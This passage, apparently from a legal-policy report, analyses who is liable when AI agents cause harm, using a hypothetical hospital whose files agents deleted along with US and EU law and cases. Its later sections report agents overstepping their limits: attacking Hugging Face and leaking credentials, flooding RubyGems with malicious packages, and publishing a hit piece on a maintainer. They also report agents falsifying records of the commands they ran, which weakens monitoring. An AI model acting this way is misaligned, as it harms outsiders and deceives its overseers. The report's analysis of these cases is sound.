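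The decision binds no other court, and the hospital, unlike Moffatt, never relied on anything a chatbot told it. Still, Moffatt did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or trained its underlying model. The company that deployed the chatbot was liable to him, and it could take up the error with its suppliers afterwards.

The liability of a deployer that sells an AI product to other businesses is less clear, because it can argue that its customers make the decisions. Workday, which sells recruitment software, argued this when Derek Mobley sued it after more than 100 unsuccessful job applications. One rejection had arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate, and his case now covers age, race, disability and sex. American employment discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents. In July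 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to its software. She distinguished this from using a simple tool such as a spreadsheet, which only applies criteria the employer has set.

*Mobley v. Workday* is still running, and no court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In a June 2026 hearing the judge called it "odd" for a Californian company to argue that California's civil rights laws did not apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. She then let the claims under those laws proceed, as Morgan (2026) reported in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*. More than 15,000 applicants have joined the age claims since May 2025, when the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective action.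 On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to split the collective action into individual lawsuits, and she will hear the request on 9 March 2027, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

Agency law more often makes a company pay for what its agent did, but Mobley uses it to make the agent answer for work that its clients delegated. The employers remain liable for their own hiring. The hospital cannot bring the same claim, because no discrimination statute covers its lost files. But if a separate deployer had supplied the deletion service, the hospital could borrow Mobley's reasoning and argue that a company whose software decides which files to delete has done more than supply a tool. The deployer would blame the operator's settings, and the best evidence against the deployer would be its own standing instructions, test records and earlier complaints.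 Reed and colleagues note that deployers are often smaller and less technically able than developers, although they do the adapting in the settings where people get hurt. The hospital may therefore find it harder to collect a judgment against a deployer than to win one.

It is harder to establish how often the links belong to different companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors. It uses the EU AI Act's definitions, so a "provider" is the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, even if another company trained the underlying model. Some companies were both provider and deployer of the system that caused the harm, but the study does not give their share of the incidents.

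A company's earlier risk disclosures might give a claimant evidence that it foresaw a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues found that a company had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where it only provided the system, 38% where it both provided and deployed it, and 24% where it only deployed it. These disclosures can be too vague to help much, such as the warning in one Microsoft filing that "AI algorithms may be flawed."

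When the researchers also counted companies that had supplied a component, such as the model inside another firm's product, they added only 53 incidents. This is weak evidence that suppliers rarely contribute to harm. The sample covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator, and it leaves out OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any of those companies except Alphabet. Incident databases also depend on press reports, and journalists may name a product without mentioning whose model it uses.

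### The agent operator

The operator usually faces the simplest claim, that it gave an agent too much power and too little supervision. As in England, the hospital cannot treat the agent as a careless employee. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A contract the program makes within its permissions can bind the operator, but an injured stranger normally has to prove carelessness.

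The user's main defence is that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Reed and colleagues explain that the user chooses an agent's goal, but the agent chooses the means and may recruit other agents that turn out to be untrustworthy. They cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its decision. The user may also not know about a risk because a supplier kept it confidential or never noticed it.

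This defence is weaker against a negligence claim, which requires the defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. An operator that lets 40 instances delete files overnight can foresee that they might delete the wrong ones, even if it had no idea how they would get into a hospital's network. The instructions, permission settings and logs would show what the operator allowed, and any warning on its screen would show what it knew. If the operator used a false account, the hospital must first find out who it is.

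### What AB 316 leaves open

California's AB 316 bars the excuse that the AI acted on its own. Judges were already unlikely to accept that excuse, which limits the law's effect. The Canadian tribunal rejected a similar one without any special statute. According to Mills, a narrower Connecticut law, in force since October 2026, prevents employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated tools.

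Under AB 316, a developer cannot argue that it is not liable because the model deleted files autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, so the developer could argue that no careful company would have expected the model to behave like that. Because the two arguments are similar, courts will have to decide where one ends and the other begins.

Under the statute's wording, every company that developed, modified or used the AI loses the defence. This answers Srinivasan's objection that the statute does not specify which company loses it when three companies' agents interact. The host's position is less clear, because running the model sounds like use, but the host will say that its customer is the user.

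Srinivasan's argument about proof is stronger. Agents often leave no record of what they passed to each other, so a claimant may be unable to show which one caused the harm. *Summers v. Tice* (1948) could help. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held that each hunter had to prove that he had not fired the shot, and that both were liable if neither could. If the hospital showed that two developers had each released an agent without basic testing, and that one of the two agents must have deleted the files, it could ask a court to apply the same rule. *Summers* would not help if only one of the developers had been careless and nobody knew whose agent had deleted the files.

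### Contracts that move the loss

While the hospital sues, the companies will check their contracts with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, which host their own models, use broadly similar terms for business customers. The table summarises the standard terms they had published by 2025, but both companies revise these terms, and large customers often negotiate different ones.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
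|---|---|---|
| Cap on what either side owes the other | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, with exceptions | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions |
| Outsiders' claims that the provider covers | Claims that its services infringe intellectual property | Claims that paid, permitted use or its outputs infringe intellectual property |
| Outsiders' claims that the customer covers | Claims about the customer's own applications, its inputs or its use in breach of the terms | Claims about the customer's inputs or its use in breach of the rules |

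The last two rows describe indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal bill. Suppose a deployer paid a provider $40,000 last year and then lost business because the model malfunctioned. The deployer could recover at most $40,000, however large its loss. If an outsider sued the provider for $30 million over the deployer's product, the provider could, under OpenAI's terms, ask the deployer for the whole sum, because the cap does not apply to indemnities. Neither company promises to cover a customer whose agent wipes a stranger's files.

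These agreements do not reduce what the hospital can claim, because the hospital did not agree to them. In *Vandermark*, the court held that the limits on the dealer's obligations in the sales contract did not affect its strict liability for the injuries, even though the driver had signed the contract. An indemnity is worth only what the company that gave it can pay, and the operator can pay only $50,000.

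The hospital can also use the terms as evidence. A host that reserves the right to monitor and suspend its customers will find it harder to say that it had no means of stopping the agents, though it can still deny that it had a duty to use those powers. An instruction to customers to have a person review important actions may protect the developer, because it is a kind of warning, and may count against an operator that ignored it.

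### The hospital's claim in California

If the case reached a Californian court, the hospital would first have to show that its loss was more than financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a huge gas leak sued for income they lost when residents moved away. The state's supreme court rejected the claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. The hospital would have to persuade the court that wiping records from its own servers damaged its property. If it failed, its negligence claims against all four companies could fail, however careless they had been.

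If it succeeded, the operator would probably lose, because it chose the permissions and left the instances unattended, and AB 316 would stop it from blaming the AI. The hospital would recover $50,000 from the operator. The comparison test might then make the fine-tuner liable too, adding $2 million, but the hospital would still be about $28 million short.

Only the host or the developer could make up the difference. The developer can defend itself with the component-parts rule and the fine-tuner's changes, although California law protects a maker less than New York law does when the maker could have foreseen the changes. The hospital's best chance against the developer is an internal document showing that the developer knew of the fault and did not warn people. To recover from the host, the hospital would have to show that a complaint or automatic alert reached the host in time to act, and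 defeat the Section 230 defence.

This evidence matters a great deal in California. Under a measure that voters approved in 1986, each defendant owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering, but defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses. The hospital's loss is entirely economic, so if a jury found the host even 1% at fault, the hospital could demand the full $30 million from it. The host's lawyers would therefore have little reason to argue its share down from 10% to 5%. They would put most of their effort into showing that nobody at the company had reason to look at that account before the files were gone.

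## How does European law divide responsibility along the chain?

If the hospital and all four companies were in the European Union (EU), two laws from 2024 would matter. The AI Act gives companies duties and lets public authorities fine those that neglect them, but the victim gets none of the money. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Act gives individuals little beyond the right to an explanation and to complain to a regulator. The revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people sue for compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The two laws use different tests to identify the responsible company, so a fine-tuner with almost no duties under the Act may still owe damages under the Directive.

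### Providers and deployers

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, which market an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU under their own name or trademark, even if someone else developed it for them. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A company that only offers a system to others is not a deployer. The company that sells the invoice-chasing agent would normally be a provider, and the building firm that uses it would be the deployer.

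An API host that serves another company's model has no obvious place in this scheme. Real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). (CERRE is a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.)

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems intended for uses the Act lists in eight areas, such as recruitment, education and justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. Clearing out old files is not a listed use, so the operator in the hospital's case would have few duties under the Act, even though its agents could severely disrupt a hospital.

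The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses, 16 months later than the original date. The duties for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

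### When a customer becomes the provider

A company further down the chain can take over the provider's duties. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
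- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of a change of purpose. A company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a tool that sends it CVs and returns a ranked list of applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even though it has not altered the model.

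The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of service might be enough. This is fair to a developer that never wanted its chatbot to judge job applicants, but a company that ignores the sentence takes on all the duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

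Companies that supply models or other parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

Article 25 is harder to apply when nobody chose the new purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, staff in a personnel department use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates, and it is unclear whether their employer has become a provider. The answer could be even less clear if a manager asked an agent to deal with a full inbox and it began ranking the job applications it found there. Schnurr concludes that the rule suits such systems badly because their purpose emerges from what they do, not from anyone's decision about how to use them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more broadly that requiring providers to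 disclose information does not solve the problem of responsibility scattered among many companies.

### A third of the original training

Article 25 covers AI systems, but the Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission proposed a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

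Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. A common estimate of the computation used is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or 6 × 10^24 operations. A fine-tuner that adjusts all the weights would have to train on about 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold of 2 × 10^24 operations.

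Fine-tuning on a billion tokens of bookkeeping letters would take 6 × 10^20 operations, about one part in 3,300 of the threshold. Removing safeguards can take far fewer. Doing so with 100 examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10^16 operations, about one part in 33 million of the threshold.

If the fine-tuner cannot find out or estimate how much computation the developer used, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models. Even the lower threshold is more than 500,000 times the computation those 100 examples require.

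The European Commission (2025) acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, and expects more to do so as fine-tuners use more computation. A high threshold is reasonable because a small company that teaches a model to write better invoices should not have to take on a developer's paperwork. But computation measures how much training someone did, and even a short training run can make a model much more dangerous.

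The Commission could still pursue a fine-tuner that uses less than a third of the original computation, since that threshold is only an indicator. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that they also do not specify whether successive modifications count together. Three rounds of fine-tuning at 15% each would total 45% of the original computation, although each round is well below a third.

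Even a fine-tuner above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data used for them. It has to assess and reduce wider risks only if the original model was in the systemic-risk class. If the fine-tuning is done through the developer's API, the developer may count as the modifier because it still controls the weights.

In the hospital's case, then, the fine-tuner would almost certainly not be a model provider. The developer would be a provider, but might not have to give the fine-tuner any documentation. The Act exempts developers from that duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses systemic risk or they charge for access.

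### A patient sues for her injuries

Suppose one of the deleted files recorded a patient's allergy. A doctor who cannot see the file prescribes the wrong drug, and the patient's injuries cost her $200,000 in care and lost earnings. The patient could sue under the Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their national laws.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines products to include software. This settles in EU law the question that Character Technologies disputed in Megan Garcia's lawsuit. According to its preamble, the definition applies whether customers download the software or use it as a cloud service.

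The patient has to show that the software was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the software's foreseeable uses, whether it can keep learning, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

That last factor could matter for AI systems that feed into each other. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four systems from different suppliers for surgery patients. The first rates each patient's risk. Another monitors patients on the ward and is slower to raise the alarm for those with a low rating. A routine update improves the first system but shifts its ratings, so the alarm may work less well. Perhaps nobody has substantially modified any of the systems in the AI Act's sense, but an injured patient could still argue under the Directive that a supplier should have foreseen how its product would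 interact with the others.

### Which companies are liable?

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that caused the defect, provided the component was integrated under the product manufacturer's control. A component can be intangible, so a model can be one. It can also be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so hosting the model might count too. The patient could sue an API host that had served a faulty version of the model. A host's failure to read its logs would be much harder to describe as a product defect.

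Component makers are not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions, a defence that resembles the American rule for parts suppliers. The manufacturer of the finished product, however, is liable for damage caused by defective components it integrated.

A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the operator assembled its deletion agent from the adapted model and other software, the patient could sue it as a manufacturer. If the operator bought a finished agent and merely used it carelessly, the Directive would not make the operator liable, and the patient would have to sue for negligence under national law.

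The fine-tuner is much more exposed than under the AI Act. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. If product safety rules set no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. The Commission's one-third guidelines apply only to the AI Act, and there is no minimum amount of computation here, so fine-tuning a model on 100 examples to remove its safeguards could be enough.

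Such a fine-tuner can defend itself by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that it did not affect. This makes sense for a bicycle with a new motor and old brakes, but fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, so there may be no unaffected part. The fine-tuner would probably have to compare its version with the original instead, as in the American claim.

The developer could argue that the model was safe when released. Manufacturers are normally not liable for a defect that probably arose later, but they lose this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within their control. Control includes consenting to someone else's modification, and an open-weight licence usually allows anyone to modify the model. Courts will have to decide whether this general permission counts as consent.

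Developers that release weights may also try to rely on the exclusion for free and open-source software, which applies only to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts a model for other researchers could probably use it, but a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services probably could not, because supply in the course of business can be commercial even when it is free. A company that builds the university's model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects.

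If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a company that handled warehousing, packing or dispatch, though software seldom needs these services. If she cannot identify any of these companies in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. A developer with no European presence may have none of these substitutes.

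Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the whole $200,000 from the fine-tuner alone. Neither a contract nor a third party's share in causing the harm reduces what they owe her.

Contracts can affect how the companies divide the loss afterwards. European law lets a small software company agree with its customer that the customer will not pass a loss back to it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that the German and Slovak draft laws omit this rule. The German government considers it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

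### Getting the evidence

The patient does not have the test results or the logs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help someone facing millions of lines of logs.

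A court must presume the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Breaking into a stranger's network and wiping its files may well count as an obvious malfunction for an agent. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of injury is typically consistent with the defect.

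Another presumption applies in technically difficult cases. If the patient shows that a defect or its causal link to her injury is likely, but proving it remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume it. A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

These rules would help someone suing over a model whose behaviour even its developer cannot fully explain. They are less useful for identifying the right company to sue, because the patient needs a defendant before she can ask for its documents. If the operator kept no record of which model it used, there may be nothing to disclose.

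Defendants can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer might use this defence for behaviour that no test had revealed. The relevant time includes the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, so the defence is harder to use for a company that keeps updating its model after researchers have published findings about the problem.

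### Twenty-seven national laws

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) The 1985 directive still covers older products. A court may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot launched in 2025 and updated every month since is still the same product.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. People cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company before their country has written it into national law, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline might have to rely on older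 national law.

The Directive is supposed to provide the same protection everywhere, but the national drafts differ. Finland's omits the defence for undiscoverable defects, which most of the other published drafts keep. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also use wording that may make the presumption for technically difficult cases easier to obtain, and Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this.

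### What the hospital could recover

The hospital could not recover any of its $30 million under the Directive, because only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's injury, care costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| A psychological illness that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Family photos wiped from a nurse's home computer | Yes |
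| The hospital's deleted records | No. The hospital is not a natural person, and it used the data professionally |
| Income the hospital lost while its systems were down | No |
| A caterer's lost orders from the hospital | No. The loss is purely financial |

If the hospital compensated the patient, national law might let it take over her claim and recover what it had paid her. It could recover at most $200,000 this way, which would not restore the files. To recover its own loss, the hospital would have to sue for negligence under national law, where the Directive's presumptions do not apply.

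### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, for claims based on fault. It would have left each country's negligence law in place but made cases easier to prove. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page describes two main changes. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, and presumed a causal link. The claimant would still have had to prove the rest of a negligence claim, and the defendant could have rebutted the presumption.

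These rules would have helped the hospital only a little. The system involved was probably not high-risk, in which case the hospital could not have used the disclosure rule, and the presumption of causation would have applied only if causation was excessively difficult to prove. The hospital would still have had to show which company was careless.

Supporters of the proposed AI Liability Directive thought it would cover harms that product liability does not, such as discrimination. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* gives the example of a job applicant treated unfairly by an AI system. Verfassungsblog argues that victims need the directive's help because companies hold the technical information, and that the prospect of paying damages gives companies another reason to obey the AI Act.

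National governments showed little interest in the proposed AI liability rules, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people doubted that Europe needed them once the Product Liability Directive covered software. The Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement. It gave formal notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

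The argument that the two directives overlapped is weak for businesses and other organisations, since the Product Liability Directive does not compensate them. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, also justified the withdrawal by saying the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across the member states. But withdrawing it also leaves the rules fragmented, because each country keeps its own negligence law.

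*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, made a stronger case against the proposal. Bertolini considered the Commission's original text worse than no legislation, according to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025). He also wanted to avoid fragmentation, but recommended replacing the fault-based approach with strict liability for a single responsible operator of each high-risk system. This would also spare victims from working out which company to sue. It would help the hospital only if legislators classed file-deleting agents as high-risk and the operator had more than $50,000.

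## How can an act by one of many AI instances be traced to a person?

A negligence claim needs a named defendant, and the hospital starts with only a wiped server and some traces of whoever was on it.

Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity, the link from an AI's action to the human or company responsible, to the checks banks make on their customers. Police who know who opened an account can question that person, but they still have to prove that the person laundered money. Likewise, the hospital could trace the deletions to the operator and still have to prove that the operator was careless. Arbel and colleagues also expect people to resist being traced. Anyone who runs agents risks a lawsuit over them, so even a user with no bad intentions has some reason to prefer agents that are hard to identify.

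Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to penalise AI agents directly, because the people who built and used an agent may have taken reasonable care and still not known what it would do. This requires thick identity, which distinguishes one agent from others as a lasting unit. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree, and argue that it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, since the employee knew the plan and could have dropped it without giving anything up. To penalise an AI agent in the same way, the law must be able to identify it and the agent must have something to lose. Their proposal for companies run by AI agents is meant to meet both conditions.

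The comparison with an employee is weakest for short-lived instances, because an instance that deleted the hospital's files may have ended minutes later, while the employee still exists the next morning. The hospital needs only thin identity to sue, because none of the 40 instances has any money.

### Seven hundred agents, one company

If one company starts every instance, a victim rarely needs to know which one did the damage, because the company's own conduct is usually the same for all of them. For example, an operator might set the permissions for 40 instances and leave them all unattended. The individual instance can still matter as evidence. If 39 instances stayed within their instructions and one did not, the operator could blame the model rather than its own settings.

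The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that the number of agents may matter little. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

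Thick identity would have been hard to establish. One agent named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. A second agent with the same task took a similar name, became the first one's designated successor and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators initially thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project. A court that wanted to punish the ringleader would have to decide whether that was one agent or two. Hugging Face would not have to settle that question to trace the acts to OpenAI, which had developed both models and started every agent.

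Establishing that the agents were OpenAI's took longer. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to an account on another company's storage service, where agents had been keeping files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face users' credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face's evidence contained the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

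Each company therefore had half of the proof, and they matched the halves because OpenAI asked. Attribution took much longer in another case. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with malicious packages. OpenAI's role became public only in September, when outside researchers traced the campaign to its agents and the company confirmed it, as reported in CyberScoop's *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (2026).

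OpenAI also controlled what the METR team could examine and publish. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could remove any non-public information from the published report. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

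Public authorities may also lack full information about incidents. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

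Suppose instead that 700 customers had each started one of the attacking agents. Hugging Face would need to know what each agent did. One found 14 users' credentials and posted them on the board, others broke in, and some may have contributed only advice. American law can make people jointly liable for a common plan if they agreed to it or knowingly gave substantial help. These customers would reply that they had never heard of each other. Their agents had coordinated, but that does not amount to an agreement between the customers.

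### One agent, nobody's name

Even a single agent can be hard to trace to a person. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to Matplotlib, a plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent then published an article attacking his character. When Shambaugh described the episode in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent's owner was still unknown.

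The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous, so most of what is public about their role comes from their own account. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called it a "social experiment" and rotated between models from different companies. The operator has apologised and says they neither ordered the article nor read it before publication. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh noted that the operator had not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

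Rotating between models meant that no provider could see everything the agent did. Some providers may still have been able to identify the operator, because a provider that charges for its model usually has its customers' payment details. GitHub, which hosted the article, would also have had a record of the account. If Shambaugh wanted to sue for libel, he could file a claim against an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make these companies identify their customer.

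But American courts protect anonymous speech. Many follow a version of the rule in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), which requires a claimant to produce evidence of a sound claim before learning the speaker's name. Shambaugh would also have to guess which providers to ask.

### Can a company know what its instances know?

Negligence depends on what a defendant should have known, but fraud, many crimes and some awards of punitive damages depend on what it actually knew. That knowledge is harder to establish if each of 40 instances had a different piece of the warning.

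Courts have considered the same problem with employees. In 1983 and 1984, a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by giving a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report these withdrawals to the government, but it did not. At the bank's trial, the judge told the jury that if one employee knew part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the federal appeals court in Boston approved this "collective knowledge" instruction, reasoning that large companies should not escape liability by dividing information among departments.

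The lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that later readers had made too much of the case, which they saw as being about a bank that had deliberately avoided learning its duties. The jury also had to find that the bank broke the law wilfully, and adding up facts cannot establish that. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a similar jury instruction because it allowed a jury to find guilty knowledge by combining innocent pieces of information from employees who had never been in contact. The English judge Patrick Devlin had made much the same point in *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), saying that two innocent states of mind do not add up to a dishonest one.

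Suppose one instance read the hospital's name on the server, a second had the operator's client list, which did not include the hospital, and a third deleted the files. If the instances had been human clerks, the Boston court's rule would let a jury find that the operator knew it was deleting a stranger's records. But the law treats a company as knowing what its employees know because they are its agents, and American agency law generally treats a program as a tool.

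In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a company knew when its software acted for it. During a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer had known and expected, and ruled for B2C2. This approach makes sense for a program that follows fixed rules, as B2C2's did. But someone who gives an AI agent a one-line goal may never have thought about what the agent ends up doing, so the same approach could make knowledge almost impossible to prove.

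The hospital could argue instead that messages between the instances are the operator's own records. Under a comparable rule in American commercial law, an organisation has notice of a fact from the time when reasonable office routines would have brought it to the right person's attention. If a similar rule applied here, the operator would be responsible for whatever a sensible monitoring system would have reported to its staff. This standard is fair but close to an ordinary negligence test, and a criminal court would probably require more.

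Collective knowledge is a better fit for the people around the agents than for the agents themselves. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. Someone who had to prove what OpenAI knew could try to combine what its different teams had seen.

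None of this would work across companies. If the three instances belonged to three unrelated customers, combining their information would mean holding each customer responsible for facts that only another customer's agent had found.

### Logs and the accounts behind them

The API host's log is usually the best place to start, because it ties each request to an account. In England the hospital could ask a court for a Norwich Pharmacal order requiring the host to identify the account holder. The order is named after a 1974 case in which the House of Lords made customs officials identify the importers of a drug that infringed a patent. The officials had done nothing wrong, but they had been caught up in the importers' wrongdoing and knew who the importers were. An innocent host is in much the same position.

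The log may be deleted before anyone looks for it. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted API customers' logs after 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A claimant in California usually has three years to sue over damaged property. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home internet connection, the FBI arrives after three months, about two months after a 30-day log would have been deleted. An American company generally has to stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, so the hospital's lawyers should write to every likely host at once. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an agent that clears out old files probably isn't high-risk.

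European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright cases. OpenAI objected on its users' behalf, and the obligation ended that September. The US Stored Communications Act stops some online services from giving private litigants the contents of a customer's messages, but it lets them reveal who the customer is. The hospital could therefore still get the customer's name even if a court applied the Act to an AI host.

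Logs can also be incomplete or false. METR estimates that its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. These were small, obvious experiments, and METR found no large-scale falsification, but it could not rule out that agents had edited some records afterwards. A host can reduce this risk by recording traffic on a separate system that the agents cannot reach.

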